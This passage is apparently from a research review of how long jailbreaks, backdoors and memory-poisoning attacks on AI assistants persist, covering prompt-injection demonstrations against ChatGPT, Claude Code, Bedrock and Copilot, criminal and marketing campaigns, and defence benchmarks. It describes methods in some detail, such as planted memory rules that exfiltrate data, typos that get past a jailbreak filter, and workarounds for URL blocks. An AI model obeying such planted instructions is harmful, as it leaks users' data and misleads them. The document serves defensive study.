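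These periods run from the first to the last sighting of any prompt in a family. People kept revising the wording, and a prompt may stay online after it stops working, so the figures overstate how long any one version worked. Secrecy may help a prompt last. Members of one Discord group asked others not to share the group's prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and that family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

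Shen and colleagues also tested prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They combined 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI prohibited. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families: average | Large families: best prompt | Other families: average | Other families: best prompt |
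|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, but the November one stopped most of the jailbreak prompts from working. It didn't make the model more cautious about the questions themselves, since the model still answered about 42 per cent of them when the researchers asked directly. This rate is high because the prohibited subjects included political lobbying and financial advice, which the model often discussed. After that update, the model was less likely to answer a question with an old jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly.

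The model even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on the wording, because random typos in 10 per cent of the words raised the best large-family prompt's success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without changes.

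The exact wording of a jailbreak can therefore stop working while the idea behind it still works. An application that stayed on the March or June version would have missed the November protection. How long a jailbreak lasts depends partly on when the model's maker releases a new model and partly on when each developer switches to it.

Popularity is a poor substitute for this kind of retest. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes on the website JailbreakChat to simulate which prompts people would choose each day, and the dominant prompts change over time. A prompt may lose votes because it has stopped working or because people have found a newer one. A popularity count could also easily miss the three less popular prompts that still worked after the November update.

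*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a broader retest, combined 11 jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions and tested them on four Llama and eight GPT models. The jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same model family. This supports the view that safety training has improved, but the study compared different models rather than one product across its updates. Smaller models also sometimes resisted a complicated jailbreak because they could not follow it, without identifying the request as one to refuse.

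Huang and colleagues found that several methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because Huang's team counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the original harmful question. Some methods reword the question so much that the model answers a different one, which other studies may count as a success.

The method used to judge whether a jailbreak worked can greatly change the measured success rate. On 330 responses that people had labelled, eight such methods were right between 29 and 81 per cent of the time, and two of them missed every successful attack. If one study reports 80 per cent success on an old model and another reports 30 per cent on a new one, the drop may come from differences in scoring. Researchers who retest a jailbreak need to score both versions of the model the same way, as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

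### When the weights change

An ordinary jailbreak does not change the model's weights. It can contribute to a change only if someone later trains the model on the conversation or on other material the attacker supplied. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), covers attacks of this kind. One of its examples, from 2023, showed that attackers could make chatbots produce toxic language by feeding them toxic inputs after deployment.

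Clearing an assistant's memory can't undo a change to the model's weights, because it changes only what the model reads. If a saved note contained the trigger for a backdoor, clearing the memory may hide the problem, because the model then behaves normally until the trigger arrives from somewhere else. To remove the cause, the operator has to retrain or replace the model.

The review uses "persistence" in a different sense from the one that applies to memory and databases. It asks whether a poisoned model still misbehaves after someone has changed the model or its use. Fendley and colleagues found 65 relevant papers and distinguish three kinds of persistence, with some papers covering more than one:

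- Despite defences (35 papers): the attack still works when the defender tries to detect or remove it.
- After further training (23 papers): the attack survives fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples.
- Across tasks (20 papers): the attack still works when someone adapts the model to a different job, such as translation instead of answering questions.

They measure all three as the attack success rate after the change, which can mislead without the rate before it. If an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, the training may have cut the rate from 95 per cent, or the attack may never have succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

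ONION, the defence researchers tested most often, looks for words whose removal makes a sentence read more naturally. This catches a nonsense word used as a trigger, but nearly all the attacks in the review remained effective against it. Attackers got around it by using several trigger words, a natural sentence, or a particular grammatical style. Another defence resets some of the model's weights, but the poisoned association may remain in the earlier layers if it resets only the later ones.

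Further training gave mixed results. In one study, where headlines about future events triggered the backdoor, fine-tuning on clean examples removed it completely. The review cites 11 other papers in which clean fine-tuning did not reliably protect the model, including one on backdoors that affect the code a model writes. These counts don't show how likely a real backdoor is to survive, because researchers who design attacks often try to make them durable. Combining fine-tuning with either removing some weights or mixing in weights from a clean model looked more promising. All four papers that tested either approach found it effective.

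Whether an attack persists across tasks depends partly on what the attacker knows. Some attackers target a general model without knowing how it will be used, while others are assumed to know the eventual task. Fendley and colleagues found that many papers leave this assumption unstated. An attack that still works on a new task the attacker prepared for may do much worse on one the attacker didn't anticipate.

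An attacker may need to poison only a small part of the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as the smaller ones, although they trained on far more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

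That finding concerns how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasts. It does not establish that the behaviour would survive all the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than answering harmful requests on cue, so a lasting jailbreak may take more documents.

### How to tell whether an effect has lasted

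A tester could begin with two identical copies of an application, jailbreak one, and give the other a harmless conversation of the same length. The second copy is the control. Both would then receive the same harmful requests later in the conversation, after a change of subject, after a summary, and in new sessions. At each point, the effect of the jailbreak is the difference between the two rates:

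effect = rate in the attacked copy − rate in the control

As a hypothetical example, if the attacked copy answers 30 per cent of the harmful requests and the control answers 22 per cent, the jailbreak accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points. The control needs a conversation of its own because ordinary use can also change a model's behaviour. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models can perform much worse over a series of ordinary requests than on single ones, and that persuasion over several turns can shift their stated positions.

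Each request can affect the results of later ones, because it adds text to the conversation and perhaps to the memory. The tester could avoid this by saving the state of both copies after the attack and running every later test from a fresh duplicate. The tester could then clear the conversation, the memory and any retrieved documents in turn. If the difference between the copies disappears when only the memory is cleared, the memory was probably responsible. If it remains when all three are cleared, the cause may be the weights or a store the tester overlooked.

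The tester also needs a dated record of every change to the model, the system prompt and the safety filters. If both copies answer 10 per cent of the requests a month later, the jailbreak may have worn off by itself or an update may have blocked it. Companies can change any of these without telling users, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell which happened. Keeping a copy on the old version would help where the provider allows it.

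The studies discussed so far provide the least direct evidence for the saved jailbreak. The memory experiments mostly planted false facts, preferences or instructions for ordinary tasks, and their success doesn't show that a stored note can keep overriding a model's refusals.

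## What has been shown in real products, and what have attackers done?

Researchers have made planted text persist in products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and usually told the company before publishing. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible at the time, but not that anyone used it on a real victim. There is much less public evidence of real use, mainly a marketing practice that Microsoft described in February 2026 and a malware campaign that began in May 2026.

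### An email that copies itself

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm (malicious software that copies itself from one system to the next) that spread by email. As Brodt and colleagues describe it, the attacker emails a prompt to someone whose AI assistant searches old emails for context. The message stays in the email database until a search retrieves it. A role-playing jailbreak then gets the model to follow the prompt and copy it into the email it is writing. The recipient's assistant can store and retrieve that copy in turn. The worm could also leak data and send spam.

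Brodt and colleagues describe the target of Morris II as email assistants in general, and don't name a product or report a company's response. Morris II is therefore better evidence about this type of application than about any particular product.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), extended it to free and paying users at the start of September. By then the security researcher Johann Rehberger had attacked it. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) describes two reports he made to OpenAI. The first showed that an attacker could plant false memories. The second, a month later, included a working attack that stole data. TechSpot writes that the second report was the one OpenAI's developers paid attention to.

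In the second attack, the user only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a malicious web link. This planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the macOS app send a copy of everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered to the attacker's server. The leak continued in future chats, according to Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

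In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that stopped the ChatGPT macOS app from leaking data through the images it displayed, but Candid.Technology reports that websites and documents could still get ChatGPT to save malicious instructions. A memory planted before the update could presumably have stayed in the account and been used again if someone found another way to leak data. OpenAI advised users to review their saved memories, which would help only those who recognised the planted one.

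### A poisoned session summary

In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* showed how to poison memory that an application writes automatically. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions, then adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

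The victim asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the summariser's instructions so that the summariser would treat it as a command and not as part of the conversation. The assistant behaved normally during this first session because the hidden text had nothing to do with the victim's question. The summariser then saved the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. When the victim came back several days later to book a flight, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker.

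Someone who tested only the first conversation would have found nothing wrong. But Unit 42 had not enabled Bedrock's optional filter for prompt attacks, which Amazon says provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that this filter and an optional check on users' input can stop this attack, though it reports no test with both enabled. It does not call the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. The demonstration is most relevant to developers who have not enabled these protections. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who opened the page.

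### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT can connect to a user's email, files and other services through what OpenAI calls connectors. By the time the security company Radware tested connectors in September 2025, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and from opening web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how its researcher, Zvika Babo, got around both barriers. The first worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. Babo put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules to its memory. The first rule was that whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT should find an email from the attacker with a certain subject line and follow the instructions in it. The second was that ChatGPT should save any sensitive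 information the user shared. The rules applied in every new chat, and the user had to share the file only once.

Radware used this to leak data, and separately showed that altering a stored medical history could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, a common way to leak information. Babo got around that restriction by supplying complete addresses in advance, which ChatGPT could use unchanged.

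Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. Radware (2026) announced the flaw on 8 January. In its timeline, the company reports a "100% success rate" for an improved version of the attack but does not give the number of trials. Bugcrowd, the service that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days, which is stronger evidence than the percentage. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as does Palo Alto Networks.

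### MemoryTrap

Cisco attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, through software packages. Developers often use packages that other people wrote, and installing one can automatically run a script. In Cisco's test, the user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, the user approved, and the installation ran the attacker's script.

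The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt. The script also changed a global setting so that attacker-controlled text entered the context window before every user message, and it altered the command that starts Claude Code so that automatic memory would turn back on if the user had disabled it. The compromise survived new sessions and reboots.

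Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it every time. Cisco then planted false security rules. When asked where to keep an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), the poisoned assistant recommended putting it directly in a source file that the project's other developers would receive. It gave no warning and offered to create the files.

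OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer carry the same authority. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

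Anthropic has a point, since an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal files and install ordinary malware. MemoryTrap provides little evidence about whether a stranger could poison Claude Code's memory with text alone. It helps an attacker stay hidden, because bad security advice from a trusted assistant can end up in the developer's own work and remain there after someone cleans the machine.

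Cisco researcher Idan Habler makes a broader claim in his interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). Its introduction describes a single poisoned memory spreading across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). Cisco's own write-up demonstrates the spread across sessions and projects on one machine, and mentions other team members only as people who might pick up the insecure practices.

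### Remote control

An attacker gains remote control when a stored instruction makes the application fetch new instructions. The two conditions Brodt and colleagues name are persistence and the application's ability to fetch untrusted data from the internet. The model must also follow the fetched instructions, and the attacker's source must stay available.

A demonstration from October 2024, ChatGPT ZombAI, met these conditions. The attacker planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking certain GitHub issues, public discussion threads on a code-sharing site. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did by editing a thread, without altering its memory again.

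Brodt and colleagues count only one other case of remote control through prompts, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. It began with a link that put a prompt into Copilot, which then repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server. The attacker's control lasted only as long as the session.

ZombieAgent arguably belongs with them. Its first rule made ChatGPT take instructions from an email, so an attacker could have changed the orders by sending a new email with the same subject line. Brodt and colleagues do not mark it as remote control, perhaps because Radware used the rule for one fixed purpose. Blocking web addresses is not enough to prevent remote control, because an attacker can also send orders to an inbox that the assistant reads.

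Other attackers may need the model only long enough to install malware. In demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and the coding agent Devin, an injected prompt got the agent to run a program, which then installed conventional remote-control malware. Erasing the agent's memory would not have ended the compromise, because the malware provided the persistence and remote control.

### Spread

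An attack can spread when one application's output becomes another's input. Morris II used email, and a later demonstration called AgentHopper used code repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep a project. An infected coding assistant writes the attacker's prompt into a repository, where it stays and can infect another developer's assistant that reads it.

For a malicious instruction to spread between applications, the first application must be able to write somewhere that others read. This is easier if no person checks what it writes. Its model must copy the instruction accurately enough for it to work again. The next application must then retrieve the copy, and its model must follow it.

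In a version of ZombieAgent separate from the memory attack, a malicious email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The attacker's server then emailed the same message to each address. Brodt and colleagues list this as self-replication, but by Radware's account the model never copied the prompt. Cutting off the attacker's server would therefore have stopped ZombieAgent from spreading, but not Morris II.

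Brodt and colleagues write that spread changes the ratio of injections to compromised systems from 1:1 to 1:*n*. That alone does not produce a large outbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that each infected assistant sends the prompt to 20 people, 10 per cent of them use a vulnerable assistant, and the attack works on 30 per cent of those assistants. Each infection then causes an average of

20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6

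new ones. Because this is below 1, the outbreak dies out after about 2.5 infections in total, including the first. If 40 per cent of recipients use a vulnerable assistant, each infection causes 2.4 new ones, and the fifth round alone adds about 80. A worm that fails today could therefore succeed simply because more people at a company adopt the same assistant.

An attack can spread without persisting. In Prompt Infection, an October 2024 demonstration, a prompt passed between agents working together, and Brodt and colleagues classify the attack as having no persistence. But persistence gives a worm more chances to spread, because an assistant that keeps retrieving an infected email may include it in replies for months.

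### The table of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues compiled 36 "incidents and studies" from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked which stages each one reached. The figures below come from counting the entries in their table. "Lateral movement" is their term for spread.

| Period | Cases | Persistence | Remote control | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
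| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 1 | 8 |

The share with persistence appears to rise from 42 per cent in 2024 to 57 per cent in the last period, but small changes in the counting nearly remove the increase. The paper's text gives the 2024 count as five in one place and six in another, and one of the twelve later cases, Reprompt, lasted only a session. With six cases in 2024 and eleven afterwards, the shares are 50 and 52 per cent. The zero for 2023 is also doubtful, because Greshake and colleagues showed persistence in a test application that year.

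The table also cannot show how often attacks happen, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases. Researchers publish what is new and interesting, and more of them were studying these products in 2025 than in 2023. An increase in published cases may reflect more research, more vulnerable products, or both.

The table is more useful for showing which products researchers have compromised. Seven of the seventeen persistent cases involved workplace tools, such as Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one, called GeminiJack, an attacker could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data just by sharing a document or calendar invitation with someone who used it. In another, ForcedLeak, researchers found that Salesforce's Agentforce still trusted an expired web domain, which an attacker could buy for $5 and use to receive stolen customer records.

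Four more cases, all from July and August 2025, involved coding assistants, which attract attackers because they can run programs and often have access to passwords. The remaining six included one involving Google Assistant, in which a calendar invitation could lead it to operate smart-home devices and secretly stream video from the user.

Most of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, though the paper calls them incidents. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, which Brodt and colleagues single out as the first real financial loss. They mark that case as having no persistence.

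### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of real attempts to poison memory involves ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

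Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Some prompts were only instructions to treat a site as a reliable source. The most aggressive ones put a full advertisement into the assistant's memory, with product features and selling points.

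The researchers traced the practice to free tools that produce such buttons. One of them, a package called CiteMET, supplies ready-made code for websites. According to Microsoft's post, these tools are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

A prefilled prompt arrives where the user's own words would normally go, whereas most of the attacks described earlier reach the model as outside content, such as a poisoned web page or email, which an application can at least try to treat as untrusted. Users are entitled to ask an assistant to remember something, so the assistant has less reason to reject such a request when it comes in a prefilled prompt.

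Microsoft did not show that any of the companies' prompts changed a real user's later recommendations. In the one example it staged, a popular assistant saved a fictional website as a trusted source. The post's main story, about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking such a button, is also invented. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked.

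Laboratory results make it plausible that these buttons have an effect. When Wang and colleagues used a web page to ask Claude Code to remember to rank one seller first, it ranked that seller first in about two-fifths of later sessions. But that experiment used a different route and a single small model, so we can't use its result as the success rate for these buttons, which is unknown.

The figure of 50 is also hard to interpret as a measure of how common the practice is. It counts different prompts, regardless of how many people clicked each button. Searching email would miss buttons that appear only on websites, and Microsoft does not say how many links it reviewed. Examples from 31 companies are not enough to support its description of the technique as "already widespread".

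This fits the definition of persistence if it works, because a stranger's instruction stays in the assistant's memory and affects later answers without the user's informed consent. Some people would call it aggressive marketing and reserve the word "attack" for something worse. Microsoft compares it with adware, software that keeps showing a user unwanted advertisements. A criminal could use the same button to recommend a fraudulent investment site.

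### TrapDoor

A campaign with clearly criminal aims followed a few months later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Socket found at least 34 malicious packages, in more than 384 versions, on three sites where programmers download code. The earliest activity dated from 22 May 2026. The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers but stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

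Several of the packages also added hidden text to .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md, files that the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code read for standing instructions. The text contained instructions to run a supposed security scan that would find secrets and send them to the attacker. An assistant that followed these instructions could repeat the theft in later sessions.

The attackers also tried a method that did not require infecting a developer's machine. They opened pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's code) on well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. The changes would have added the same kind of instruction files. If a project had accepted one, anyone who later opened its code with a compatible assistant could have loaded the attackers' instructions. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether this would work.

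TrapDoor is good evidence that criminals now see assistants' instruction files as a place to persist, but much weaker evidence that the method works for them. The Hacker News does not report that any project accepted the changes, that an assistant ran the false scan, or that anyone lost data this way.

To survive, the malware also added itself to the programs that the computer runs on a schedule or at startup, as malware did long before language models. If it kept stealing passwords for a month, these older methods alone could explain it. Its Python packages fetched their code from the attackers' web page each time, which gave the attackers a form of remote control without a language model.

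Like MemoryTrap, TrapDoor used package installation to write to files that a coding assistant reads, though nothing in the reports connects the two. Anthropic's change in response to Cisco concerned saved memories, but TrapDoor wrote to a separate instruction file, and removing the authority of one file does not necessarily protect the others.

### Is criminal use rare?

Neither campaign produced a confirmed victim of a persistent attack on an AI application. The third-party copy of MITRE's catalogue lists context poisoning only as "Demonstrated", its label for laboratory results, but Microsoft classifies the prompts it found on real websites as context poisoning. The label is reasonable if real-world use requires proof of harm, but too low if attempts count.

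Criminals may have little need for these methods yet. Anyone who can run code on a victim's computer already has reliable ways to keep that access, whereas an assistant may ignore a planted memory or fail to load it. Poisoned memory is more useful to someone who can reach only the text an assistant reads, or who wants to influence its advice rather than steal a file. This fits what Microsoft found, since conventional malware wouldn't help a company that wants assistants to recommend it more favorably.

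The lack of confirmed victims is also weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware. A poisoned memory is a sentence in the user's account, with no malicious program for antivirus software to find, and the assistant may still complete the user's task correctly. Microsoft's suggested searches find suspicious links and the people who clicked them, but not what the assistant saved afterwards. The companies that run the assistants could check how many accounts contain the planted sentences and whether later answers used them. Microsoft's post includes no such count, even for Copilot.

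## How can a lasting compromise be prevented, found and removed?

A defender can stop a stored attack when the application saves the planted text, when a later session loads it or when the model acts on it. If every defence fails, someone has to notice the damage, find the text that caused it and remove every copy.

### Before the application saves the text

The most direct defence is to restrict which sources can add text to the retrieval database or the assistant's memory. A company can build the database only from documents that named employees have approved, and it can stop the assistant from saving memories while it reads email or web pages. This keeps out text from strangers, but it also stops the assistant from learning from emails and support tickets, which may be what the company wanted it to do. The restriction fails when an attacker takes over an approved source, for example by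 stealing an employee's password or buying a supplier's expired web domain.

Provenance is a record of where a stored item came from and what wrote it. It allows later checks to treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own, though it blocks nothing by itself. Agents easily lose this record when they rewrite what they have read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted material in one task and condenses it into a memory, which then carries more authority in a later task than the original source deserved. To prevent this, software outside the model has to label the item and copy the label to every summary that draws on it. The drawback is that if one sentence in a long summary came from a web page, the whole summary counts as untrusted, and after a few months that could be true of most of the memory.

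Rewriting can also remove details that limit a claim. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a supplier's PDF contains an attacker's payment instruction and states that a temporary procedure applies only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date. On 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on them less.

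An application can also ask for the user's approval before it saves anything to memory. This should stop notes that look odd, such as a rule to copy every message to an unknown address. However, each request interrupts the user, and people who see many of them may approve them without reading. Even a careful reader can approve a plausible lie, such as a false note that a supplier has changed its bank details. Applications that summarise every session automatically, like the travel assistant that Unit 42 attacked, save their summaries without asking for approval.

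Screening needs less of the user's attention. A program or a second model examines candidate memories, usually one at a time, and rejects the suspicious ones.

### Where screening stops working

The benchmark *MemPoison* (July 2026), which shares its name with the attack that disguises trigger phrases as names, measures how well such screening works. The researchers checked 1,227 cases by hand and ran them on ten models and three kinds of memory. Each case has a clean run and a run with planted text, which can arrive from the user, in a tool's output or in a message from another agent. The cases cover three levels of attack:

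- Direct corruption puts the whole attack in one record, such as a false statement that a company's software service has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- Compositional corruption spreads the attack over several records. One says that the company has two deployment environments, another that the new one responds faster, and a third gives the new one's address. The agent is misled only when it reads them together.
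- Dormant corruption has no effect until a particular task comes up. An example is an instruction to send a blind copy of the end-of-month financial report to an outside address.

The table shows the corruption rate, the share of poisoned runs in which the model responded as the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
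| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Second model judges each record before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| PromptGuard, a prompt-injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check prevented about 90 per cent of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56 per cent of the compositional ones and 64 per cent of the dormant ones. Checking a single record as it is saved does not provide enough information to catch the latter two kinds reliably. Each fragment of a compositional attack is plausible by itself, and a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject ordinary facts about the company's systems. A dormant attack causes harm only in a context that does not yet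 exist when the agent saves the record.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing records from the retrieved set and running the model again. The influence of a record, Δ, is how much the response changes when the record is gone. For two records *i* and *j*, the interaction is

Ω = Δ*ᵢ* + Δ*ⱼ* − Δ*ᵢⱼ*,

where Δ*ᵢⱼ* is the change from removing both. Suppose an attack needs two fragments, and removing either one restores the correct answer, a change of 1. Removing both also gives a change of 1, because the answer is already correct, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Two records that act separately would have an interaction of 0. Compositional attacks had an average interaction of 0.176. Dormant records had more influence when their trigger was present than in a normal context, by 0.242 on average.

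An attacker who splits a text into fragments needs the search to return all of them together. On average across the defences that screen text before saving it, the fragments got into memory but the search did not return them all in 39 per cent of these split-text cases. When the search did return them together, 84 per cent of the attacks worked.

*MemPoison* overstates the case against screening for dormant attacks. The second model that judged each record prevented about 75 per cent of dormant attacks and 73 per cent of direct ones. More dormant attacks got through mainly because more of them worked without screening. The instruction about the financial report also names an outside address, which a good judging model could flag before anyone writes a report.

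Combining defences reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks, from 94.4 to 93.8 per cent without an attack. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability reduced accuracy to 61.3 per cent and still left the corruption rate at 58.6 per cent. Newer models were not reliably safer. Without a defence, GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate, at 66.9 per cent, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.7 per cent.

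PromptGuard and the other defences borrowed from work on prompt injection left corruption rates of roughly 27 to 31 per cent. Dash and colleagues also found that such defences only partly protect against memory poisoning. Text from tools and other agents caused more corruption than text from users, so a developer who can restrict only some sources should probably start with those two.

### When a later session retrieves the text

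Separate indexes limit which users and tasks a poisoned record can affect. The application keeps each user's memories apart, or keeps public web pages apart from approved documents, and searches only the collection that a task requires. Separating users' memories would stop the attack by Dong and colleagues from reaching other users, because it needs a shared memory. However, one employee's assistant could then no longer use memories from a colleague's sessions. Separation doesn't help when the attacker's text is already in the victim's own memory or in the approved collection.

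An application can also rank passages by how reliable their sources seem. In the *MemPoison* tests, this cut compositional corruption from 51.7 to 17.0 per cent, probably because the attack can fail if even one of its fragments drops out of the results. It barely reduced direct corruption, which needs only a single record to remain in the results.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) introduced a more elaborate filter, RAGDefender, in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. It compares the retrieved passages with each other and removes suspicious ones before the model reads them. It relies on the fact that an attacker who plants many passages for one question tends to make them very similar. In one dataset, the average similarity between poisoned passages was 0.976, compared with 0.309 between genuine ones.

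For a question that one passage can answer, RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages to remove. It sorts them into two groups by similarity, then picks the five most distinctive words and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it treats the larger group as poisoned. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as poisoned. The size of the poisoned group is the estimate. To choose which passages to remove, it finds the most similar pairs among all the passages and removes those that appear in such pairs most often. For questions that need facts from several passages, it makes the estimate by counting the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

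Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on Natural Questions with four poisoned passages for every genuine one. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it reduced the attack success rate from 89 to 2 per cent. Two earlier defences, RobustRAG and Discern-and-Answer, reduced it to 69 per cent and 24 per cent respectively. RAGDefender needs no extra calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per question, roughly a twelfth of RobustRAG's time. When there was no attack, RAGDefender lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2 per cent and did not measurably change the other models' accuracy.

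The filter also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. When they made their passages less similar to each other, 15 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 97 per cent without the filter. When they reworded the passages with synonyms or new sentence structures, 8 to 13 per cent succeeded. The filter was much weaker with BlendedRAG, which combines several search methods. There, an average of 62 per cent of attacks still succeeded at six poisoned passages to one genuine passage. Kim and colleagues warn that results may be inconsistent when a system retrieves more than ten passages.

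Attacks that use a single document should worry a developer more, because a lone planted passage has no near-copies for the filter to detect. The paper reports one such test, on the small model Vicuna-7B, in which the attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The Natural Questions tests may also have been easier for the filter, because only one of the five genuine passages retrieved for each question contained the answer and the others were merely related. A company's database might instead hold four copies of the real leave policy and one forgery. The filter could then remove the genuine copies because they are similar, and keep the forgery.

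### What a low attack success rate can hide

In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong argued in *Prevented is Not Protected* that the usual measure of such defences leaves out too much. They recorded four answers to each question, one for each combination of with or without poisoning and with or without the defence. Comparing these answers shows which attacks the defence prevented (*P*) and which questions it newly got wrong in the attacker's favour (*J*). The defence's net benefit is *P* − *J*.

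One test used an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. The test covered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires facts from several passages, with one poisoned passage per question. The defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60.

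TrustRAG looked useless in that result because the test counted any response that contained the attacker's answer as a successful attack. When the researchers read the 40 responses that had changed, they confirmed that TrustRAG had prevented the attack in 16 of the 20 cases where it seemed to, but had introduced the attacker's answer in only 6 of the 20 where it seemed to. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer in order to question it. A language model used as a judge classed 11 responses as endorsing the attacker's answer with TrustRAG, compared with 35 without it.

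Even the judge's count does not show whether TrustRAG is useful, because a system can avoid false answers by giving vague ones. On 200 unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. The judge is also not fully reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on 69 of 100 responses, although most disagreements were over responses it had marked as uncertain.

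Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse the attacker's answer more often. By the judge's count, the rate rose from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions.

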